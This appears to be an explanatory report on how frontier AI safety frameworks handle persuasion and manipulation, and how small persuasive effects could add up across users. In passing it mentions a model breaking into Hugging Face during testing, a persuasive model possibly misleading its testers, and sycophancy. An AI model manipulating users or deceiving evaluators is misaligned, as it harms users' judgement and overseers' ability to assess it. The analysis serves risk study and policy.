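# AI persuasion: capability thresholds for single models and harms that build up across deployment

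## What is a capability threshold, and how has persuasion been treated under one?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model for dangerous abilities before release and add safeguards if those abilities are too strong. Critics say this method suits persuasion badly because persuasive AI does most of its damage through small influences on very many people, so no single model may ever look dangerous in a test. Are they right, and if so, what should developers do instead of, or in addition to, testing before release?

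Persuasion is any communication that changes what a person believes or does. This definition is deliberately broad and covers a campaign leaflet, a doctor's advice and a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. It does not imply harm. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. For example, a chatbot might play on a lonely user's fear of losing it instead of presenting good evidence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that generative AI brings a new kind of risk, partly because a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can change its approach mid-conversation in response to what the user types.

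A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer sets in advance and at which it says a model needs extra safeguards. A pre-deployment gate is a rule that the developer may not release a model over the threshold until it has judged the safeguards sufficient. Both concern what a model can do and leave out exposure, meaning how many people meet a persuasive influence, how often and for how long. Critics object to this omission because they worry about accumulative harm, which builds up from many uses, none of which is severe on its own.

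### How a gate works

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an ability could lead to severe harm, and sets a threshold at the point where that account becomes realistic. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the upper threshold, Critical, if it opens an unprecedented route. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous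 new agent, or could run the whole process of engineering one without human help.

OpenAI then tests the model's peak capability, the most it can do, because a determined attacker would try to draw out its full ability. Testers use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolding they have (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may find a better technique after release. It runs a set of automated tests on every covered model and chooses a score for each test beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. It uses slower checks, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, to confirm the automated results.

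The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study. If the model is below the threshold, the group may recommend no further action, and the framework then requires none.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways its planned deployment could lead to severe harm, picks safeguards against each, and decides how to measure whether they work. It might train the model to refuse, monitor usage closely enough to catch a malicious user in time, or restrict who gets access. A second document, the Safeguards Report, records how effective these measures are and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision,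 and a committee of the board oversees it. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the duty to apply safeguards begins while OpenAI is still developing it.

If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It promises to say so publicly, to check that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival.

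In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

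Capability thresholds make sense for weapons and computer break-ins. If a model can walk a novice through making a pathogen, one malicious user is enough to cause harm, so testing what the model can do at its best comes close to testing how dangerous it is. Thresholds fit less well when harm depends on how many people use the model. OpenAI re-tests an existing model after a significant change in the conditions of its deployment. Its examples include fine-tuning by customers, release of the model's weights and significant new features, but not a jump in the number of users.

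### Persuasion as a graded risk

Persuasion used to have its own threshold. In the first version of the framework, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion, which also included tests of deception and social engineering. Each kind of risk had four levels, and OpenAI defined those for persuasion by the human work that a model could replace.

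| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already everywhere and have little impact |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with an ordinary person | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, scams and phishing |
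| High | As persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Enough to move almost anyone to act against their own interest | A superhuman persuader, usable to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

A model at the Critical threshold could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief", even where the belief "goes against their natural interest". This is an extreme standard. Advertisers, preachers and confidence tricksters all fail to convince most of the people they approach, whereas a Critical model would have to get nearly everyone to act as well as agree. The High threshold is vaguer. It doesn't specify who counts as a country-wide change agent, and it is hard to see how a tester would compare a chatbot with one. OpenAI called its thresholds from Medium upwards speculative.

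Under the release rule, OpenAI could release a model that scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI based the Medium line on the reasoning that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes effort, such as a door-to-door conversation or a polished podcast, and that a model makes all content up to its own level nearly free to produce. A Medium model could therefore affect politics and marketing in the same way as hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". This argument about volume is close to what critics of thresholds now say about small influences on many people, and OpenAI made it in 2023 about a model that its own rule allowed it to release.

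The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a model it put into ChatGPT, describes tests of persuasion in both text and audio. Testers used several methods to draw out the model's abilities, including custom training where relevant. The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards and low in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest risk rating in any category, so persuasion alone raised GPT-4o to medium overall, which still allowed OpenAI to release it.

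### Why the second version leaves persuasion out

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version has a list of five criteria, and OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of them:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
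3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with such limited means, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

Cheap persuasion might well pass the fourth test, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it wasn't previously possible at that scale or cost. It would have more trouble with the third and fifth tests.

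Small individual harms can meet the severity criterion if enough people suffer them. If 800 million people each lost $250 to a chatbot's bad advice, the total would be $200 billion, which is the right order of magnitude. The definition more firmly excludes harms that aren't measured in deaths or money, such as a swung election, lower public trust in the courts, or slightly worse beliefs about vaccines among a million people. These count only once someone traces them to deaths or financial losses, and the longer and more complicated that causal path is, the harder it is to meet the first two criteria as well.

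The fifth criterion concerns how quickly harm is felt. Harm that builds up over years is not felt at once, so it can qualify only if it is irremediable. But slow harm usually looks remediable, since there seems to be time to notice it and change course. A risk made of many small effects therefore almost never qualifies, even if its total is enormous. The motive is reasonable, since a company has limited attention for emergencies, and a harm that people can fix after it starts does not need a threshold in the way that a pandemic does. OpenAI also notes that its other safety work covers many harms that don't meet the criteria.

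OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which suggests but does not establish that the missing criterion is severity. Its stated reason was that many of the challenges require solutions at a "systemic or societal level". In the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would address persuasion risks through the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. According to the framework, OpenAI also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body for labelling the origin of digital content, and supports state bills on the subject in Florida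 and California.

These measures address different problems, and some are poorly suited to persuasion in conversation. Labeling a video as synthetic helps viewers who would otherwise think it was real, but a label does little for someone who already knows he is talking to an AI and changes his mind anyway. Restrictions on campaigning address customers who break the rules, but not influence that no customer intended. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effect on emotional well-being. That work is more relevant, but no release depends on it.

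Two further changes got less attention. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, the new group for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but might one day cause severe harm. It did put nuclear and radiological risks there, which had also lost their place. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels for every category, saying they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. This removed the scale on which GPT-4o scored borderline medium, so readers can't tell from OpenAI's ratings whether its later models are more persuasive.

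### The argument over the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected the first reactions in a Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a company that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He interpreted it as moving persuasion from a core risk to a matter for society, regulators and usage rules, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

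Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies moving the goalposts by demoting a risk just as their systems approach it. Her concern has some basis, since GPT-4o's highest risk score was for persuasion. But that score was a full level below any that would have held up a release, so if OpenAI moved the goalposts, it did so while GPT-4o was still some way from the threshold.

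Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision to drop the persuasion category ignores context, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. She was arguing for keeping the category, but her point is at least as good a reason to doubt the old thresholds. OpenAI had tied Medium to typical human content and Critical to a model that convinces almost anyone, so a model that swayed only thirteen-year-olds would have met neither description.

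An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not cleared him to talk, defended the change. He thought it was reasonable to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion through terms of service. He mainly argued that testers find persuasion hard to evaluate before release, and that the risk is more amorphous than help with a chemical attack or a hack. OpenAI had managed to give GPT-4o a persuasion score, so some measurement was possible, but his doubt seems well placed when it comes to whether such a score tracks real-world harm.

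In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects at greater length. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But the old Critical level described a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their interest, and he thinks society could do nothing about such a model, even if people knew in advance and tried. He says much the same of the High level. A preparedness framework exists to track dangers long before they arrive, and he thinks OpenAI has instead left this one to others who cannot solve it.

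This reply is close to true by definition. If a model can persuade nearly everyone, it can persuade nearly all the regulators, journalists and engineers who would have to respond. How worrying this is depends on whether such a model is possible, and the 2023 framework described one without giving evidence that it is possible.

Mowshowitz's second argument assumes less. He guesses that persuasion failed the fifth criterion, which requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and he agrees that if people can muddle through a harm once it begins, that is a good reason to leave it out. But persuasion may prevent its own reversal, because the people who could stop it would have been persuaded not to, and a strong enough model could convince its own testers that it was not persuasive. He expects this to begin well below Critical. The argument can also be extended to gradual harms. If a population's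 views drift over ten years of chatbot use, people may no longer regard the drift as damage, and then nobody would want to reverse it even if they could. That would need evidence, since people also change their minds back and rival persuaders push in other directions.

Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that medium-level persuasion should be handled elsewhere in the company and by society at large, and this includes a moderately persuasive model with a vast number of users. They disagree about the super-persuader. Restoring the old High and Critical thresholds would meet his objection, but it would still permit the cheap, moderately skilled workforce of 2023.

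### Google's manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), published a third version of its own framework with a level for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version (3.1, dated 17 April 2026), still includes that level.

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum capability a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In section 2.2.3, a model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" when it is manipulative enough in its interactions with people to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be one "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

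The last part of the definition could in principle cover accumulative harm, because expected harm is a total that can consist of many small amounts. The first part weighs against this reading, because a model that slightly influences people on everyday subjects does not substantially change beliefs in high-stakes contexts, however many people it influences. Google warns that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the level may change considerably.

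Google recommends only moderate security for a model that crosses its manipulation threshold ("Security level 2+", meant to prevent theft of the model's weights). Manipulation does its damage relatively slowly, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so Google thinks costly protections are hard to justify. OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons for dropping the category, whereas Google keeps the threshold and uses them to decide how tightly to guard a model that has crossed it.

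If Google's assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to a significant or severe risk. Google weighs the risk that remains after safeguards only if a model has reached a misuse level. One factor it may then consider is "the scope of the deployment", since small private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones.

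Google thus accepts that scale matters, but it considers scale only if a model reaches the manipulation level. Two products running on a model that falls a little short of that level would get the same verdict, even if one had ten thousand users and the other a billion.

Google says that the framework complements its other responsibility practices and that the company learns from monitoring after release. It also reassesses later versions of a model, but the trigger is a meaningful gain in capability, so adding another half a billion users would not by itself lead to a new assessment.

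The main addition in version 3.1 is the Tracked Capability Level, which is meant to identify significant risks that appear below the critical levels. Google set such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for misalignment and AI research. It set none for manipulation, though it says more may follow.

### OpenAI since the removal

Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun to address manipulation again, in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements, including California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for its most serious risks. The new document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, covering the strategic distortion of human behaviour,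 including influence operations and election interference.

The other three risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) each have tiers describing what a model at each stage could do, but harmful manipulation has only a paragraph. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that many of these risks are best dealt with by "system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than by evaluating the model before deployment. This is close to the position of the critics, who count OpenAI among the companies they criticise. It is also more convenient for a developer, since monitoring after release never delays a release. Whether the approach is a good one depends on what the monitoring can detect.

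This document sets a far lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework does. The systemic risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the losses have to arise "from a single incident", so harm that accumulates over many incidents also fails this test.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) in The Next Web. Two events prompted the rewrite. Astra appeared to be nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattack, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Neither event involved persuasion. The most concrete measure OpenAI announced that day was a system that monitors a model's internal activity as it works. It is meant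 to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and it uses roughly 20% more computing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's safety reviews at length, with sandboxes, monitoring and evidence of aligned behaviour at each stage from training to release.

As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI had not published a rewritten framework. The April 2025 version, which does not cover persuasion, was still in effect, and OpenAI had not indicated whether the next version would include persuasion again.

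On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, one of the places to which it had moved responsibility for persuasion, around five values. One of them is human agency: models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A model that followed this would not manipulate anyone. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

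## How can small persuasive effects add up to serious harm?

OpenAI's new text on human agency is about how a model treats the person it is talking to. A model could follow it in every conversation and still nudge a hundred million people slightly towards the same opinion. Critics of capability thresholds worry about influence of this kind, and their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A conversation with an AI system changes a person's beliefs or behaviour by a small amount on average.
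2. Very many people have such conversations, and many have them again and again.
3. The changes don't cancel out, or, if they cancel on average, they still hurt some people badly.
4. The changes last long enough to build up, or at least until people act on them.
5. The result leaves people or institutions worse off.
6. Therefore AI persuasion can do serious harm even if no single conversation is harmful and no single model reaches a capability threshold.

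The conclusion follows if all five premises hold. The premise about the number of users is the least controversial. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users earlier in 2026, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. The other premises need evidence. An experiment that measures opinions right after one conversation supports only the claim that conversations change people a little.

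### Where the argument comes from

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or the permanent ruin of civilisation. In the decisive case, which most earlier writers had in mind, the cause is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions build up, "weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

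Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation is one of five problems that grow together. For years, propaganda tailored to each reader has deepened people's distrust, while surveillance, insecure devices, mass unemployment and violations of rights have also caused harm. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and the existing divisions make it harder to restore order.

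Kasirzadeh's thesis describes different kinds of damage that make each other worse, followed by a trigger, rather than many small shifts in opinion that add up to a large one. Her comparison with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate, comes closer to the argument about persuasion. That argument also doesn't require the collapse of civilisation, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her thesis that covers lesser catastrophes.

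She considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. She replies that recognising the complexity lets people design better monitoring, though she grants that such monitoring needs significant development. She explains why monitoring would be useful, but does not show that it is feasible or say how to set the critical points to watch for. She would keep control of individual powerful systems, and wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

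Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, build on her work and apply it to ordinary use. They coin the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They attribute it to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant confirms the same account and learns which explanations the user likes.

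They think people overlook such harms partly because a reviewer can find a dangerous answer in a log but has nothing to inspect when someone's judgement gradually declines. The causes are also hard to identify. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or he may have turned to it because he was already isolated. Researchers who report only averages can also miss a group of users who are getting worse.

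Li and colleagues do not claim that repeated use is harmful in itself. Repetition helps people learn, and good advice is supposed to change what people think or do. They mention research in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while after using them. In their view, anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and examine whether AI use contributed to it. Their paper and Kasirzadeh's make arguments about where to look for harm, but neither measures it.

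### Why reach can matter more than strength

A simple model of the total effect is:

total shift = people reached × average shift per person

Researchers usually report the average shift, compared with a control group, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Multiplying this shift by the number of people gives a total in person-points. A chatbot that shifts 10,000 people by 10 points each produces 100,000 person-points, while one that shifts 100 million people by 0.1 point each produces 10 million, a hundred times as many.

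A tester would worry more about a system that shifts attitudes by ten points than one that shifts them by a tenth of a point, even though the second could do more harm if it has far more users. Ten points is a large effect, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found effects of that size or more on people's attitudes. A tenth of a point is too small for most experiments to distinguish from zero. But the number of users can vary much more than the size of the effect, because nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale, while one product may have a thousand users and another a billion.

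Person-points can be misleading because they treat a ten-point shift in one person as equal to a tenth of a point in each of a hundred people. A man who moves from doubt to near certainty that his medicine is poison may stop taking it, while a hundred people who each become very slightly more suspicious may all keep taking theirs. Among 100 million people, though, some will be very close to a decision. Suppose their opinions are spread evenly over a 100-point scale and each person acts only if he is above 50. A shift of 0.1 point then moves about 100,000 people above 50, while a 10-point shift among 10,000 people moves about 1,000. Nearly everyone in the larger group could still truthfully say that the chatbot made no difference to what they did.

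Real opinions aren't spread evenly, so the number of people who change their behaviour could be much higher or lower than it would be with an even spread. It depends on how many people are close to the point where a small shift in opinion would change what they do.

### What repetition adds

Now suppose a woman talks to an assistant about the same subject once a week. Each conversation moves her by e points in the same direction, and a share r of the shift she has built up survives until the next week. This share is the weekly persistence. After the first conversation she has moved by e, after the second by e + er, and after the third by e + er + er². After n conversations the total is e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the shift settles at:

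e/(1 − r)

At that level, the amount that fades during the week equals the amount that the next conversation adds. With e at 0.1 point, the results depend heavily on persistence:

| Weekly persistence (r) | Time for a single shift to halve | Level at which the total settles | Time to get nine-tenths of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 0.2 point | about 4 weeks |
| 0.9 | about 7 weeks | 1 point | about 22 weeks |
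| 0.99 | about 69 weeks | 10 points | about 230 weeks |

If persistence (r) is 0.5, a lifetime of weekly use only doubles the effect of one conversation (e). If r is 0.99, weekly use multiplies that effect by a hundred, and an influence too weak for a test to detect grows as large as the effect of a single strongly persuasive conversation, although this takes more than four years. A researcher who measured e perfectly but knew only that r was between 0.9 and 0.99 could be wrong about the long-run effect by a factor of ten.

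The formula also assumes that the same share fades every week. If most of a shift disappears within days but a small part is permanent, the total keeps growing. With a weekly shift of 0.1 point and a tenth of it permanent, the permanent part grows by about half a point a year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports effects that were much smaller after five to ten months but still detectable, so a pattern between these two is possible.

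In other ways, the model probably overestimates the effect. It adds up shifts without any saturation, so the fiftieth conversation moves the woman as much as the first. In practice, she will have heard the arguments before, and if she already agrees strongly, she has little room left to move. Marketers use a similar sum for advertising effects that build up and fade, and they often add diminishing returns. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions turn by turn as they talked with a language model, and found that changes became rarer as the conversation went on, with most people's views fixed from about the twenty-first turn. This is evidence of saturation within one conversation, but it doesn't show what happens over months, when people have time to forget and the assistant can bring up something new.

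Existing experiments give limited help with this. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talk2AI* that studies often measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure. To fill part of this gap, they collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, keeping the topic and model the same for each person. If first conversations have the largest effect, using the result of a one-off experiment as e in the formula will overstate the total.

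The simple model could also underestimate the total effect, because it leaves out two possibilities. People may come to trust an assistant they use every week, which would increase e, and they may repeat its arguments to friends who never use it. Li and colleagues list mutual reinforcement as one way modest effects could become serious.

### When pushes add, cancel or concentrate

Small persuasive effects add up to a large shift in average opinion only if they mostly go in the same direction. If one assistant moves half the population 1 point to the left on some question and another moves the other half 1 point to the right, the average shift is zero, no matter how many people use them.

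An AI can shift people's opinions even if its developer doesn't intend it to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the models had no explicit instructions to persuade, yet every version of the AI shifted opinions compared with the control group. The direction and size of the shift varied with the stance the model took. So a widely used assistant with a consistent lean could accidentally move many people the same way, while a market of assistants with different leans might produce little net movement. Finding out which of these is happening requires real-world data.

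AI persuasion can cause harm even if its true average effect on people's views is zero. An assistant might agree with whatever each user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. People on the left would then move further left and people on the right further right, which would widen the gap between them without changing the average.

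Rare, severe effects can also be hard to detect in an average. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one weekly user in 10,000, perhaps by feeding a delusion, and has no effect on the rest. That would be 90,000 people at the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported, or 120,000 at 1.2 billion. If each of them moved by 50 points on a scale of false belief, the average shift across all users would be 0.005 points. A trial with 1,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of including no one who would be harmed.

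Victims of this kind of harm suffer badly, unlike people who receive one of a hundred million tiny nudges, and their families or doctors may notice. But as with the nudges, the number of victims depends on how many people use the product, and the model need not be an impressive persuader. It could fail to move typical adults in a test and still be dangerous to a few people in a particular state of mind.

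Small effects from several models can also add up. For example, five assistants might each be popular with a different fifth of a country's voters and move their own users 1 point towards the same position. Each would move the national average by 0.2 point, and together they would move it by 1 point. Each developer could test its model honestly and find only a small effect. Blocking one of the five wouldn't help much if its users switched to another with the same lean. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes this risk, in which several models fail in connected ways, from the risk that everyone depends on a single model. If the assistants' leans were unrelated, their effects would partly cancel out, and adding more such assistants would bring the average effect closer to zero.

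### Why most cases can come from people at low risk

Epidemiologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* illustrates this with figures on Down's syndrome. Women under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 affected babies per 1,000 births, but they had 51% of all affected babies because they had 78% of all babies. Women aged 40 and over faced a risk at least eighteen times as high but had only 13% of the affected babies, because they accounted for 1% of births.

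A public health measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have got home safely without one. The same reasoning applies to harm. An AI assistant could do considerable damage to a population while harming each user so little that hardly anyone would have a reason to complain or switch products.

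He also saw that a cause can be hard to find when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a study comparing people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking, and researchers would conclude that the disease was genetic. If almost everyone used assistants with the same lean, comparing users would show who was most easily influenced but might miss the influence they all shared.

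Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, from a population strategy, which tries to lower the risk for everyone. A capability threshold resembles the high-risk strategy, but it identifies dangerous models instead of susceptible people. Rose didn't think people usually had to choose between the strategies, though he gave priority to the causes of a disease's overall frequency.

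Dementia follows his pattern. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues used a population sample with 29 years of follow-up. They concluded that most future cases will arise among people at normal risk, and most high-risk people did not develop dementia over the period. But this isn't true of every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of measures against smoking, points out that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases of a disease occur in that group.

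Harm from AI persuasion may fall mostly on a few vulnerable users or spread across everyone. Nobody can assume in advance which pattern applies, and it may differ from one harm to another. If delusions mostly affect users who are already unwell, recognising and protecting those users could do more good than making the assistant slightly less agreeable for everybody. That approach wouldn't work for a small political lean that affects everyone, because there would be no specific group to protect.

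The comparison also depends on how harm increases with exposure. Rose calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by a modest 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to high pressure, because risk rises gradually over a wide range and almost everyone's risk would fall a little. The harm from some beliefs may also rise gradually as people become more convinced. Other beliefs may cause no harm until a person is nearly certain, in which case moving a whole country from 20 to 21 on the scale would cause hardly any harm.

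### From a shift in opinion to a harm

If 100 million people each moved 0.1 point towards believing that vaccines are safe, the total would be 10 million person-points, the same as if they had moved the other way. The total therefore can't be used to tell public education from propaganda. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that cheap, capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, which many people would welcome.

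To claim that a measured shift in opinion causes harm, a critic has to show the steps between them. Suppose the claim is that chatbots have made parents more suspicious of the measles vaccine. The critic should first name the bad outcome, such as a rise in measles cases, then show that the suspicion lasts until the child's appointment and that some parents miss the appointment because of it. This last step needs its own evidence because people often express an opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured behaviour as well as attitudes and found sizable effects on political behaviour from conversations lasting about seven minutes. This makes the step from opinion to action more plausible in general, but it doesn't show how many parents would skip a vaccination.

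The critic also has to show that AI made the difference. Without a chatbot, the same parents might have read a worse article or asked a suspicious neighbour, so the fair comparison is with what they would otherwise have believed. Random assignment is the cleanest way to make that comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI or to no AI, and those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. Such an experiment can establish that an assistant's style caused a change in the participants, but not, by itself, that a billion users changed in the same way over several years.

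Finally, the harm has to outweigh the good that the same product does. An assistant that discourages 1,000 parents from vaccinating their children and reassures 5,000 others has probably increased the number of vaccinated children, although a child whose parents were discouraged could still catch measles.

Persuasive AI could do harm even if no one came to believe anything false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that if a few companies' assistants shape what much of the public thinks, power could pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI, even if every user had equal access to it. Someone can object to this shift without showing that any particular opinion got worse, but must show that the companies do influence opinion and that their influence has grown at the expense of the many newspapers, parties, churches and friends that had it before.

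## How much of the persuasive effect comes from the model itself?

Capability thresholds treat persuasiveness as a property of the model that testers can measure before release. This makes less sense the more persuasiveness depends on a model's later training, its instructions or the length of its replies, rather than on which model is used.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried to separate these influences in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and found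 that across 707 issues, the average model moved people by 9.4 points.

| What changed | Compared with | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, all models | The smaller model | 1.59 |
| The same increase, commercial models only | The smaller model | 0.32 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025) | The August 2024 version | 3.50 |
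| A second AI that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| The same addition, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | No such information | 0.43 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o | A 200-word message written by GPT-4o | 2.94 |

### Size, training and instructions

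Larger models are more persuasive when everything else is equal. Researchers tested this by giving open models of very different sizes the same post-training, which is the training that shapes a model's behavior after its initial learning from text. Among these models, ten times the computing power added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect.

The advantage of size was hard to see among commercial models, which developers post-train in different and mostly secret ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. Size may still matter at the frontier, since the estimate for commercial models is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for open models. But post-training alone appears to have made this version of GPT-4o over a third more persuasive than an earlier one. Hackenburg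 and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less.

A test that a developer runs only once can miss such changes. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" in 2024, so that rating could not have reflected the later version. To keep its persuasion scores accurate, a developer has to test again even after updates it may consider routine.

Other people can also post-train a model if its developer publishes the weights. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the trained copy selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training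 models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no reliable effect.

The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but in their experiment a specially trained GPT-4o selected the small model's replies. Someone with only a laptop would need a smaller model to select replies, and it might choose less well.

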